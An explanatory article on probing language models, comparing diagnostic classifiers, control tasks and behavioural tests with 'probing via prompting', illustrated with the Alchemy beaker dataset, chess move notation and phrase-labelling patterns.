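# Probing via prompting: writing a diagnostic task as text and training it together with language modelling

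## What probing asks, and how diagnostic classifiers answer

Probing is a family of methods for finding out what information a language model holds. A model trained only to continue text may also learn to distinguish nouns from verbs or track the positions of the pieces in a chess game, and researchers use probing to check. The usual method trains a small classifier on the model's internal states. Probing via prompting is a later alternative in which the researcher writes the diagnostic question as text and reads the answer from the model's output. It was developed largely in response to problems with the classifiers, so it is hard to understand without knowing how they work.

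A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability, at each position in a text, to every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the idea from Claude Shannon's experiments in guessing the next letter to the Transformer, the architecture of virtually all current language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each of which produces a long vector of numbers for each input token. These vectors are the model's activations. The last layer's vector at a given position is used to predict the next token.

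Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a more specific set of examples, which changes its weights. In prompting, the user writes text whose natural continuation is the wanted answer, and the model continues it without changing its weights.

Activations carry no labels, and nobody can tell by looking at several hundred numbers whether they distinguish a date from a place name. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies this opacity as the main motivation for probing research.

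### Labelling "a day" as a date

Named entity labelling sorts phrases into categories such as PERSON, ORG and DATE. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) illustrates diagnostic classifiers with the phrase "a day", whose correct label is DATE. Suppose the phrase occurs in the sentence "The strike lasted a day". The researcher runs the sentence through the language model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and saves the activations.

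The researcher then has to choose a layer. The simplest choice is the last one. Another is to mix them all, in proportions that training adjusts along with the classifier:

a_i = Σ_ℓ n(ℓ) · a_i^(ℓ)

Here a_i^(ℓ) is the activation of token i at layer ℓ, and n(ℓ) is that layer's share of the mixture.

The phrase "a day" has two tokens and therefore two vectors, but the classifier takes only one, so the researcher pools them by averaging or by a weighted sum whose weights are also trained. The pooled vector goes into the diagnostic classifier, or probe. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix and turns the result into a probability for each label. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) does the same with one or more nonlinear steps in between. Training on labelled phrases changes the weights of the probe and of its mixing and pooling steps, but leaves the language model unchanged. The probe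 doesn't receive the sentence, so any information it uses about the context of "a day" must have been in the vector.

The last step is to score the probe on phrases it did not see in training. Li and colleagues did this for the smallest version of GPT-2, a Transformer with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. Their linear probe labelled 87.81 percent of entities correctly, and their MLP labelled 88.43 percent correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 15.91 percent.

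Such a figure depends on more than GPT-2. Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the language model, D_O is the data that trained the model, and D_P is the labelled data that trained and tested the probe. Changing the probe or the labelled data may therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

### Has the probe just learned the task?

Li and colleagues also ran their probes on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. This network had learned nothing, yet the linear probe still reached 29.81 percent and the MLP 35.87 percent. A random network's activations contain some information about the input words, and a probe with enough labelled examples can itself learn that "a day" goes with DATE.

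Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can do unaided by giving it a task with random labels. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging keeps the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Day", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can score well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Others, including Li and colleagues, use the term more loosely, calling a probe selective if it does well on a trained model and badly on a random one.

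Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, and found that probes with almost identical accuracy could differ enormously in selectivity:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

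The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty on the random one. It also often tagged the middle word of a name like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because it ends in "s". Selectivity can even change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second, which suggests that the first layer's small advantage came from easier access to each word's identity. On harder tasks, choosing a probe by selectivity can mean giving up accuracy. In predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, the MLP was more accurate than the simpler probe (92.3 against 89.0) but had a selectivity of −0.7, and Hewitt and Liang grant that one might sometimes want it anyway.

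Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite position: always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They start from a definition. To ask how much a representation R tells us about a label T is to ask for the mutual information between them,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. A probe q does, however, have a measurable cross-entropy H_q(T | R), roughly its average surprise at the correct label, and in expectation this is never smaller than H(T | R). It follows that

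I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Every probe thus gives an underestimate, and a better probe gives a closer one. On this view, a researcher who picks a weaker probe for its selectivity is choosing a worse measurement, and it is a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. A control task gives "love" one fixed tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. They also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves so much memorisation.

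Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. If different sentences always produce different activations, as they almost certainly do, then the activations determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for any such model, and we would learn about the language but nothing about the model. Models could still differ in how easily the information can be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues end by urging the field to define ease of extraction, though they do not attempt a definition. This concession seems to describe the dispute better than their main advice does, because studying ease of extraction requires some limit on the probe, which is what Hewitt and Liang were asking for.

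Their own baseline, which they call a control function, degrades the activations instead of the labels. It removes context, leaving only a vector for the word itself, and the researcher measures how much information the full activations add. For BERT, a widely studied Transformer, they added surprisingly little. On part-of-speech tags, BERT beat simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and the most it added on dependency labels was 12 percent, in English. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, later showed that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. The two camps therefore disagree more about what a probe is for than about controls.

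Part of the problem is in the test sets. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined the entity labels of OntoNotes, a standard annotated corpus that Li and colleagues also used. They found that 70.53 percent of the test items were phrases that appear in the training data with only one label, so a probe could label them correctly from memory. With those items removed, a linear probe scored 87.95 percent on BERT and 35.83 percent on a BERT with random weights. The random network lost 29.3 percent of its accuracy and the trained one lost 5.35 percent. Plain probes can therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one quite well when fewer test items can be answered from memory.

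That remedy helps only where someone has thought to look for the shortcut. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes on Google's Gemma 3 models that separate malicious requests from harmless ones. One probe on the 4-billion-parameter model was 99.6 percent accurate on data like its training data, but only 29.5 and 34.2 percent accurate on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. Probes on the 27-billion-parameter model did no better. A harmfulness probe that fails this badly on new requests has probably learned something about the wording of its training examples.

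### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even if a probe correctly shows that GPT-2's vector for "a day" marks it as a date, GPT-2 may not use that information when it predicts the next word. Belinkov attributes this gap to the method, which trains the probe after the model's training has finished and scores it without reference to the model's own task. The probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels, but the model's predictions may depend on something else.

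Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, whose work Belinkov reviews, demonstrated the gap by building training sets in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

A more direct test is to remove the information and measure the effect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT for a property such as part of speech, removed from the activations the directions that the probes used, and repeated this until little of the property was left. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. How well a probe had done on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

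A probe can also find information that the model does use. In another study that Belinkov covers, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at test sentences that require a verb to agree with its subject. So a probe can have high accuracy whether or not the model uses the information it finds, and researchers have to intervene on the model to find out which is true.

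### Judging the model by its ordinary output

Behavioural probing examines what the model predicts, without using a classifier. The researcher builds test items on which a model with the relevant knowledge should behave differently from one without it. Toshniwal's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), gives several examples. Linzen and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia to test whether a language model prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject. Marvin and Linzen wrote pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and tested which the model preferred. Ettinger adapted tests from psycholinguistics for BERT and found it surprisingly insensitive to negation.

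Without a probe in the experiment, the score cannot be due to the probe. But this method detects only what affects the model's behaviour. Ordinary text rarely has the word DATE after "a day", so a model may represent the category but never produce its label. A researcher can write sentences in which the distinction should affect the next word, but this takes ingenuity, and Toshniwal notes that hand-built test sets are costly and often contain only a few hundred items.

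Free-form output is also hard to score. Asked what sort of expression "a day" is, a model might reasonably answer "a length of time", but this would count as wrong if the answer key contained only DATE.

### Probing via prompting, in two senses

Toshniwal describes probing via prompting as a middle way between the two. The researcher verbalises the diagnostic task, writing its question and answer as tokens the model can read and produce, and then trains the model on this text along with ordinary language modelling. To learn how the model labels "a day", the researcher writes the question as a prompt and looks at the next token the model predicts.

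Toshniwal's thesis assumes that the task can be put into words and that the model can be fine-tuned, which it already considers computationally infeasible for some models the size of GPT-3. The thesis claims two benefits. Researchers don't have to choose between a linear probe and an MLP, as they do with diagnostic classifiers, because there is no probe to select. The outputs also tend to be more constrained than in behavioural probing, because a model trained on the labels will usually answer with one of them.

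Neither of these practical gains settles the older disputes. The labelled examples now train the language model instead of a separate classifier, so it is still unclear how much of the relevant information the model had encoded before that training. A correct answer of DATE after the prompt also doesn't prove that the model uses the same information when it continues an ordinary sentence.

In the same year Li and colleagues gave the name "probing via prompting" to a different procedure. They too write the task as text and read the label from the next-token prediction, but they keep GPT-2's weights fixed and train only a prefix, a short run of continuous vectors placed before the input, to steer the model towards answering. They wanted to avoid the problem that Hewitt and Liang had raised, by having no separate probe that could learn the task. To distinguish the two procedures, Li and colleagues'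 can be called the frozen-model version and Toshniwal's the joint-training version, since in Toshniwal's the model's weights learn the verbalised task together with language modelling.

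## Writing a diagnostic task as text

To write a task as text, a researcher has to choose how to phrase the question and which tokens will count as answers. In *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of prompting methods, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) use the term "template" for a string with a slot for the input and a slot for the answer. The researcher also chooses a set of permitted answers and maps them to labels. To rate a film review, for example, one might follow the review with "Overall, it was a ___ movie" and map "excellent", "fabulous" and "wonderful" to the top rating.

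A vague template mostly lowers accuracy in ordinary prompting, but in probing it can also lead the researcher to misjudge what information the model encodes, so the wording needs more care.

### Describing the contents of seven beakers

Alchemy is a collection of short texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, built it to train programs that turn instructions into formal commands. A program first drew a random starting state and five valid actions, each of which poured, drained or mixed something. Crowd workers then saw the resulting states and wrote a sentence for each change. Users of the data therefore know what is in every beaker after each sentence without having to interpret the text.

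The workers' instructions would be hard to interpret. Some, such as "mix" or "throw the rest out", don't name a beaker. *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation* (Suhr and Artzi, 2018) uses the same data and includes the example "It turns completely brown", which means that someone has mixed the beaker just mentioned. The most detailed parser that Long and colleagues considered would generate 1,216,140 intermediate interpretations of the sentence "Pour the last green beaker into beaker 2".

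In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) only had to convert states to text, which is the easy direction. Their state translator, T, is a fixed rule that takes a world state W and returns a description of it. Suppose there are seven beakers, and the description of the starting state, T(W₀), has one clause for each. It begins with "the first beaker has 1 red, the second beaker has 2 purple" and ends with "the second to last beaker has 1 orange" and a clause describing the last beaker as empty.

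The first instruction is "throw out the orange beaker". In the description of the new state, T(W₁), the sixth clause becomes "the second to last beaker is empty", and the other six stay the same. The instruction doesn't give the beaker's position, so a model has to find the orange liquid in the starting description to work out which beaker is now empty. The translator can also describe one beaker at a time. For the fifth, it returns "fifth beaker has 4 red" before and after the instruction, which doesn't change that beaker.

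The language model in this experiment was BART, a Transformer in which one half reads an input and the other half writes an output. The input is T(W₀) followed by the instructions so far. When the task is to report the state, the output that BART learns to write is

START the first beaker has 1 red, …, the second to last beaker is empty, the last beaker is empty END

START and END are new tokens that separate state descriptions from ordinary instructions. In one form of the training, the next instruction follows END. The START token alone prompts the model to describe the present state, without a question such as "What is in each beaker now?". The model learns only from training that this description comes after START.

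Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had already written the starting states in nearly the same form, with eight tokens per beaker: "the", "first", "be", "aker", "has", an amount, a colour and a comma. Wording also affected the results of their diagnostic classifier, which compared BART's activations with an encoding of each candidate description. The classifier got 75.0 percent of beakers right when the candidates were English phrases encoded by the language model itself, and 45.7 percent when they were lists of numbers for position, colour and amount, encoded by a small network trained for that purpose.

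How many answers are possible? Stanford NLP's *SCONE Sequential CONtext-dependent Execution dataset*, the official page for the data, gives seven beakers that each hold up to four units, and Suhr and Artzi give six possible colours. We can picture a beaker as having four places, each of which holds a unit of one of the six colours or nothing. That makes seven kinds of filling. If order doesn't matter, the number of ways to fill four places from seven kinds is

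C(7 + 4 − 1, 4) = C(10, 4) = 210.

Counting by volume also gives 210: one empty beaker, 6 with one unit, 21 with two, 56 with three and 126 with four. Toshniwal and colleagues state this total without deriving it.

The count is right only if order is ignored, and in Alchemy order can matter. Suhr and Artzi treat each beaker as a stack from which one can remove only the top unit, which gives 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 possible states per beaker. The translator describes beakers by volume, so red on top of green gets the same description as green on top of red, although draining one unit would leave a different colour in each case. Because the descriptions omit order, no prompt built on them can test whether the model tracks it.

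For one beaker, a computer can easily score all 210 descriptions with the language model and pick the most probable. Seven beakers have 210⁷ possible states, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. At a million descriptions per second, scoring them all would take around 570 years for a single test item. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore score each beaker separately, which needs only 7 × 210 = 1,470 descriptions. They shuffle the order of the beakers during training so that the model doesn't learn to rely on one order. However, the seven separate answers may contradict each other. For example, the model might place the same poured unit of red in two beakers.

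### Asking about a chess position with an unfinished move

Alchemy needed a translator because its instructions don't include the state. In chess, a suitable move notation makes most of that translation unnecessary.

Players usually use standard algebraic notation, which gives a letter for the piece and the square it moves to, so Bb5 means a bishop moves to b5. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) instead used Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation, which gives the starting and destination squares, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes f1b5. They trained language models from scratch on games in this notation, with each square as one token. The vocabulary has 77 tokens: 64 squares, six letters for pieces, four for promoted pawns and three special symbols.

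Suppose a game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, and it is White's turn. The researcher gives the model these moves and adds a single starting square:

e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, b8, c6, d2, d4, h7, h6, f1

The piece on f1 is a bishop that can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, so the next token should be one of those squares. Wrong answers can indicate what the model is failing to track. If it predicts g1, it may not be tracking the type of piece, because a bishop can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not be tracking the pawn of the same colour on that square.

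This prompt has a weakness as a test of what the model knows about the board. A model trained on real games learns to predict sensible moves, so its answer depends on strategy as well as on where the pieces are. To ask where a piece stands now, Toshniwal and colleagues end the prompt with a piece letter:

e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, b8, c6, d2, d4, h7, h6, N

N stands for a knight, and the correct answers are f3 and b1. Ordinary UCI has no piece letters, so the researchers added them to some of the moves during training. In the test, the game is in plain UCI, and only the prompt that follows it has a piece letter.

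More precisely, this question is "From which square could a knight of the side to move start a legal move?", and answering it correctly takes some knowledge of the rules as well as of the board. In the same position, White has rooks on a1 and h1, but only the one on h1 can move, so a1 is a wrong answer to R even though a rook stands there. Black's knight on c6 is likewise a wrong answer to N, since it's White's turn.

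Algebraic notation would make these questions ambiguous, which is why Toshniwal and colleagues rejected it. After "e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6 B", the letter B could mean the bishop on f1 or the one on c1. Each can reach five squares, none of them shared, so ten answers would be legal. A model that had lost track of one bishop could still answer correctly by moving the other. The researcher also couldn't use B to ask where a bishop stands, because the square after the letter is normally the destination.

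### Labelling a phrase

Most tasks in linguistics don't come with a notation like UCI, but many consist of labelling a given phrase in a sentence. In the frozen-model version, Li and colleagues write all such tasks in one format, which they call a pattern. The sentence comes first, followed by a separator token (SEP), a copy of the phrase and an end token (EOS). If the task concerns two phrases, another SEP goes between them.

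Their example sentence is "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." After it come the following tokens, depending on the task:

| Task | Tokens after the sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | SEP brand EOS | NN (singular noun) |
| Constituent type | SEP is a global brand EOS | VP (verb phrase) |
| Entity type | SEP Disney EOS | ORG (organisation) |
| Semantic role | SEP is SEP The important thing about Disney EOS | ARG1 |
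| Coreference | SEP Disney SEP it EOS | True |

A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in relation to a verb, and ARG1 is one of a set of numbered roles. Coreference means that two phrases refer to the same thing.

The label has to be the single token that follows EOS. GPT-2's vocabulary splits a label name like ARG0 into several tokens, so Li and colleagues add a new symbol to the vocabulary for each label. The mapping from labels to symbols is called the verbaliser. The vectors for the new symbols start out random and stay fixed during training. The model's answer is the label symbol with the highest probability.

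The symbol for ORG therefore has no connection with the word "organisation" until training creates one. Liu and colleagues list a template that uses ordinary words, "Mike went to Paris. Paris is a ___ entity", with answers such as "location" and "organization". A model can use what it has already learned about the word "location" here, which may help it answer without training on the task. But a word's everyday sense can differ from the annotators' category, and then a wrong answer may reflect only a disagreement about the word. Arbitrary symbols avoid that problem, but the model needs labelled examples before it can use them.

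The pattern doesn't specify the task, so "SEP Disney EOS" would be the same whether the researcher wanted the part of speech or the entity type. In the frozen-model version, a separate learned prefix for each task makes up for this. The pattern also copies the words of a phrase without its position. "Is" occurs twice in the example sentence, and "The important thing about Disney" has the role ARG1 only in relation to the first. Here the second phrase makes the intended verb fairly clear, but with a single repeated word, the pattern wouldn't show which occurrence the researcher meant. A diagnostic classifier avoids this problem because the researcher gives it the vectors from the right position.

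### What a task needs before it can go into words

First, every training item needs a known correct answer. In Alchemy, the answers come from the program that generated the events; in chess, from the rules of the game; and in the linguistic tasks, from human annotators.

In other domains the correct label can be unclear. Li, Nye and Andreas also used TextWorld, which generates text adventures in which a player walks through rooms and handles objects. The game engine has a complete list of true facts, but a player who starts in the bedroom can't know that the refrigerator is in the kitchen, so the right label for that fact is "unknown". They considered a rule that players know only what they have seen or affected, but it would also have been wrong, because generated worlds resemble one another and an experienced player might guess correctly. Instead, they trained a separate BART model on game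 transcripts to predict the facts, and labelled a fact as unknown when that model's confidence fell below a threshold. The probe's score therefore depends partly on another model's predictions.

The translation into text must also be deterministic, so that the same state or label always gets the same description. Toshniwal and colleagues list deterministic translation and access to the true state as the assumptions behind their Alchemy method, and acknowledge that both often fail in real settings. A news story about a negotiation has no agreed list of entities and properties to describe, and two careful readers would summarise the state of the talks differently. If the training text contained both summaries, the model would have to learn how each reader summarises as well as the facts.

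The question must pick out only one thing. Algebraic notation fails this requirement, and the copied phrase sometimes does too. The researcher must also be able either to list the possible answers or to check the model's answer. Alchemy's 210 beaker states and the label symbols are few enough to list. In chess, a program can check any predicted square against the rules, so an answer may count as correct even if the players made a different move. Checking a full Alchemy description as a single string would be less convenient because the beakers can come in any order, so each world has 7! = 5,040 correct descriptions. This is another reason to ask about one beaker at a time.

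In the joint-training version, the researcher must also choose the question before training the model, which Toshniwal and colleagues list as one of the method's limitations. To find out later which beaker the last instruction changed, the researcher would have to train the model again, because it has no token for that question. With a diagnostic classifier, the researcher can investigate a new question without retraining the model.

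### Questions that don't fit

A diagnostic task written as text could also ask for a continuous quantity, rounded to an integer. The LessWrong post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a language model whose probabilities for the integer tokens from 0 to 999 form an approximately bell-shaped curve, with the right mean and variance for the input. A researcher could therefore also read the model's uncertainty from the spread of the probabilities.

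The same post is mainly about a property that is much harder to write as a text task. The model's activations for different inputs lie along a curved surface, and its output distributions form a similar one. No single input has "curved" as its correct answer, because the shape appears only across the activations or distributions of many inputs, which the researcher has to analyse directly.

Prompting is harder to use for questions about a single layer, because a prompted answer comes out of the last layer, after the whole network has contributed to it. With a diagnostic classifier, a researcher can test layer 5 alone. To find out which layers GPT-2 uses for a task, Li and colleagues removed a third of its 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, while training the prefix to keep performance high. They then looked at which layers the remaining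 heads were in. This roughly shows which layers the network uses for the task, but not whether the information is available at a particular layer.

Concepts that nobody has named are also out of reach, but only partly because they lack a word. Li and colleagues' label symbols have no meaning in English, so a researcher could use one for a nameless category. But the researcher would still need examples sorted by that category, and someone must already have recognised the category to sort them. A diagnostic classifier trained on labels has the same limitation.

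Sometimes the task is easy to put into words but the model can't produce the answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, studied OpenVLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs seven numbers that move a robot arm and its gripper. The researchers probed for simple facts, such as whether a bowl is on a plate or in the robot's grip, and could compute the correct answers from the simulator. They ruled out prompting because the model outputs no language, and trained linear probes on its 33 sets of hidden states instead. Accuracy was above 90 percent on most layers.

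A model may not need to produce language for prompting to work. The chess models output only squares and a few letters, and prompting works on them because a square is a complete answer to the question. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers for an arm movement, which can't express that the bowl is on the plate. It is built on Llama 2, a language model, so it could perhaps learn to write such facts out, but the extra training might change the states the researchers wanted to examine.

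## Training the task together with language modelling, and reading the answer

After writing the diagnostic task as text, the researcher has to train the model on it without worsening its ordinary predictions, and then read the model's answer. Toshniwal and colleagues tried two ways of mixing state descriptions into the Alchemy training, and had used a related method in their earlier chess experiments. In all three methods, a number p between 0 and 1 controls how large a part the diagnostic task plays in training.

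### Predicting the state or the next sentence

Multitask learning treats the state and the next sentence as two separate outputs for the same input. For one Alchemy example, the procedure is:

1. Give BART the description of the starting state, T(W₀), followed by the first i instructions.
2. Compute L_next, the loss for writing the next instruction.
3. From the same input, compute L_state, the loss for writing START T(W_i) END, which describes the beakers as they now stand.
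4. Combine the two as L = p·L_state + (1 − p)·L_next, and adjust the weights to reduce L.

A loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct tokens, so lower is better. Suppose p is 0.3, L_state is 0.5 and L_next is 1.1 (invented figures). Then

L = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.15 + 0.77 = 0.92.

If better state descriptions lower L_state by 0.1, L falls by 0.03. An equal drop in L_next lowers L by 0.07, so at this setting training gives more weight to predicting the next instruction. The model trains only on language modelling at p = 0 and only on the diagnostic task at p = 1.

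We can also treat p as a probability. For each example, we train the model to predict the state with probability p, and the next instruction otherwise. The average loss is the same as when we weight the two losses. Weighting removes the randomness but requires computing both outputs for every example.

The Alchemy training set has 3,657 texts of five instructions each. Each text gives four examples, one for each instruction after the first, for a total of 14,628. After each pass through these examples, Toshniwal and colleagues measured perplexity on separate texts, and they stopped training after five passes in a row without improvement. The stopping point therefore depended on how well BART predicted text, not directly on how accurately it reported the state of the beakers.

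### Writing the state before the sentence

Randomly added state (RAS) joins the two outputs into one. For each example, the researcher draws a random number. With probability p, the output BART must learn is

START T(W_i) END next instruction

and with probability 1 − p it is the next instruction alone.

In multitask learning, BART's context never includes a description of the current state when it generates the next instruction, so any benefit has to come through the shared weights. In RAS, the context sometimes includes the description, so the model can learn directly that an instruction to pour out the orange beaker is a poor continuation when the description lists no orange.

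Only some training examples include the state, because Toshniwal and colleagues assume that the true states are available only during training. If every example included it, the model would have to write its own description before each instruction at test time, and a mistake about one beaker could lead to a mistaken instruction. The examples without the state teach the model to continue the text directly.

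Toshniwal also tried random annotation on fiction, where no list of true facts is available. He used his own coreference system to find words that referred to the same person or thing, and added earlier mentions in brackets, as in "one of them [ they ] swipes his bat wing". He then trained GPT-2 on the annotated text. He tried annotation probabilities of 0.15 and 0.25, and kept 0.25 because it gave lower perplexity. The coreference system can make mistakes, and the model learns from those too.

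### Naming the piece in some chess moves

The chess version, randomly annotated piece type (RAP), makes a separate random choice for each move. With probability p, the researcher inserts a letter for the moving piece before its starting square. Toshniwal and colleagues compared this with a version they call "always piece type" (AP), which has the letters at test time too. For a game that begins d2d4 d7d5 g1f3, the model receives these tokens:

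| Procedure | During training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UCI | d2, d4, d7, d5, g1, f3 | d2, d4, d7, d5, g1, f3 |
| RAP, 15% | d2, d4, P, d7, d5, g1, f3 | d2, d4, d7, d5, g1, f3 |
| RAP, 100% | P, d2, d4, P, d7, d5, N, g1, f3 | d2, d4, d7, d5, g1, f3 |
| AP | P, d2, d4, P, d7, d5, N, g1, f3 | P, d2, d4, P, d7, d5, N, g1, f3 |

RAP trains the model only to predict the next token, so it doesn't need a second loss. Each inserted letter works as a small diagnostic question, with the answer immediately after it. When d7 follows P, for example, the model practises finding a pawn that can move.

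Toshniwal and colleagues call AP an "oracle" because its letters show the type of piece, which the other models have to infer. If the history contains N, g1, f3, the letter N shows that the piece now on f3 is a knight. With plain UCI, the model has to infer this from g1, where a knight starts the game. If a piece has moved several times, the model has to trace its moves back to its starting square.

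RAP at 100 percent and AP train on identical text, in which every move starts with a letter. They differ only at test time, when AP keeps the letters and RAP drops them. AP predicts moves well, but the perplexity of RAP at 100 percent was so high that the researchers left it off their graph. The high perplexity therefore comes from removing letters the model had always seen in training, not from the letters themselves.

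Random annotation reduces this mismatch but does not remove it. With letters on 15 percent of moves, the chance that a game has none in its first 51 moves is 0.85⁵¹, or about one in 4,000. The test positions all come after 51 to 100 moves without letters, so the model saw almost no such histories in training. But learning that any single move may lack a letter turns out to be enough for the model to handle long stretches without them.

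### How often to annotate

A high p widens the gap between training and use, while a low p gives the model little practice at the diagnostic task. Toshniwal and colleagues tried 5, 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The best value was 25 percent for training sets of 15,000 and 50,000 games, and 15 percent for the set of 200,000. On the smallest set, even 50 percent was better than no letters.

These rates add few tokens. An average game has about 75 moves, counting each player's turn as one, and each move takes two square tokens, which makes 150. At 15 percent, the researcher adds

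0.15 × 75 = 11.25

letters on average, so the game becomes 7.5 percent longer. At 25 percent the average is 18.75 letters, and at 100 percent it is 75, which makes the game half as long again.

The lower rate on the large set still provides far more annotation. The small set has 1.1 million moves, so 25 percent gives about 275,000 letters. The large set has 15 million moves, so 15 percent gives 2.25 million letters, roughly eight times as many. With that many, there is less reason to use a higher rate, which would widen the gap between training and use.

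Toshniwal and colleagues chose these values by perplexity on games without letters, so these are the best values for predicting moves. A researcher who cared only about locating pieces might prefer a higher value. For Alchemy, Toshniwal and colleagues tried values of p from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 but don't report which one they used.

### Reading the answer

To ask about the fifth beaker, the researcher places START at the beginning of BART's output and scores every possible description of that beaker. If a description c consists of the tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, its score is

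score(c) = Σ_t log P(c_t | input, START, c₁ … c_(t−1)).

The description with the highest score is the model's answer. All 210 candidates begin with "fifth beaker", so the probability of those words doesn't affect the choice.

Shuffling the beakers during training matters here because it puts each beaker first in some descriptions. If the description had always begun with the first beaker, "fifth beaker" would never have come directly after START in training, and the model's probabilities for what follows would be hard to trust.

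Scores like this can favour short answers, because every additional token lowers the sum. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare two common corrections. One divides the score by the answer's length in characters. The other subtracts the log probability that the answer has without the question:

s_PMI = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer).

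PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The subtraction corrects for answers that the model finds likely whatever the question is.

Both corrections are less necessary for Alchemy, because each beaker state has exactly one description and the model has trained on complete descriptions. The probability of the description can therefore be used as the probability of the state. But the score should include the comma or END token that closes the description. Otherwise the score for "has 1 red" would also include the probability of any longer description that starts with the same words.

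In chess the answer is a single token, so length doesn't matter. The researcher adds N to the game so far and takes the most probable of the 77 tokens in the vocabulary. Because several squares can be correct, Toshniwal and colleagues also calculate R-precision, which is the share of the model's top R predictions that are correct, where R is the number of correct squares. If knights on f3 and b1 can both move, R is 2, and a model whose top two predictions are f3 and c3 scores 50 percent.

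### Keeping the comparison with an ordinary language model fair

The added tokens make it harder to tell whether the extra training has helped or harmed ordinary language modelling. A model trained by RAS with p = 0.3 should give START a probability of about 0.3 at the beginning of its output, since that is how often START occurred there in training. This leaves only about 0.7 for all the words that could begin an instruction, whereas a model trained on instructions alone can give those words the full probability of 1.

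Toshniwal and colleagues therefore mask START and END when they measure the probability of the next sentence. They set the probability of both tokens to zero at every position and renormalise by dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum. For example, if START has probability 0.3, END has 0 and "throw" has 0.35, masking raises the probability of "throw" to 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5.

The chess researchers mask the piece letters for the same reason. At p = 15 percent, an ideal model would put 15 percent of its probability on piece letters at the start of each move. Without masking, the probability of every move would be 15 percent too low, and the perplexity per move would be about 18 percent too high, since 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18.

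Masking can't rescue RAS with p = 1. That model has never learned to write an instruction without a state before it, so the probability of an instruction s depends on which state z the model writes first. To get the exact figure, one would have to add up every possibility:

P(s) = Σ_z P(s | z) · P(z).

With about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible states of the seven beakers, nobody can compute this sum. Toshniwal and colleagues report an approximation instead:

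P(s) ≈ max_z P(s | z).

The approximation uses only the state that makes the instruction most probable and ignores how probable that state is. Suppose there are two states. The model gives the first a probability of 0.9, and the instruction has a probability of 0.2 after it. The second state has a probability of 0.1, and the instruction has a probability of 0.6 after it. The exact answer is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, but the approximation gives 0.6. The exact answer is a weighted average, so it can never be higher than the maximum, and the approximation therefore makes the model look better than it is.

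Finding the true maximum would also mean searching all those states. Toshniwal and colleagues don't say how they did it, though they describe the model as predicting a state first and then the sentence. If they used only the predicted state, the figure could also be too low. In the example, it would be 0.2. They warn that this model's perplexity isn't directly comparable with that of the others.

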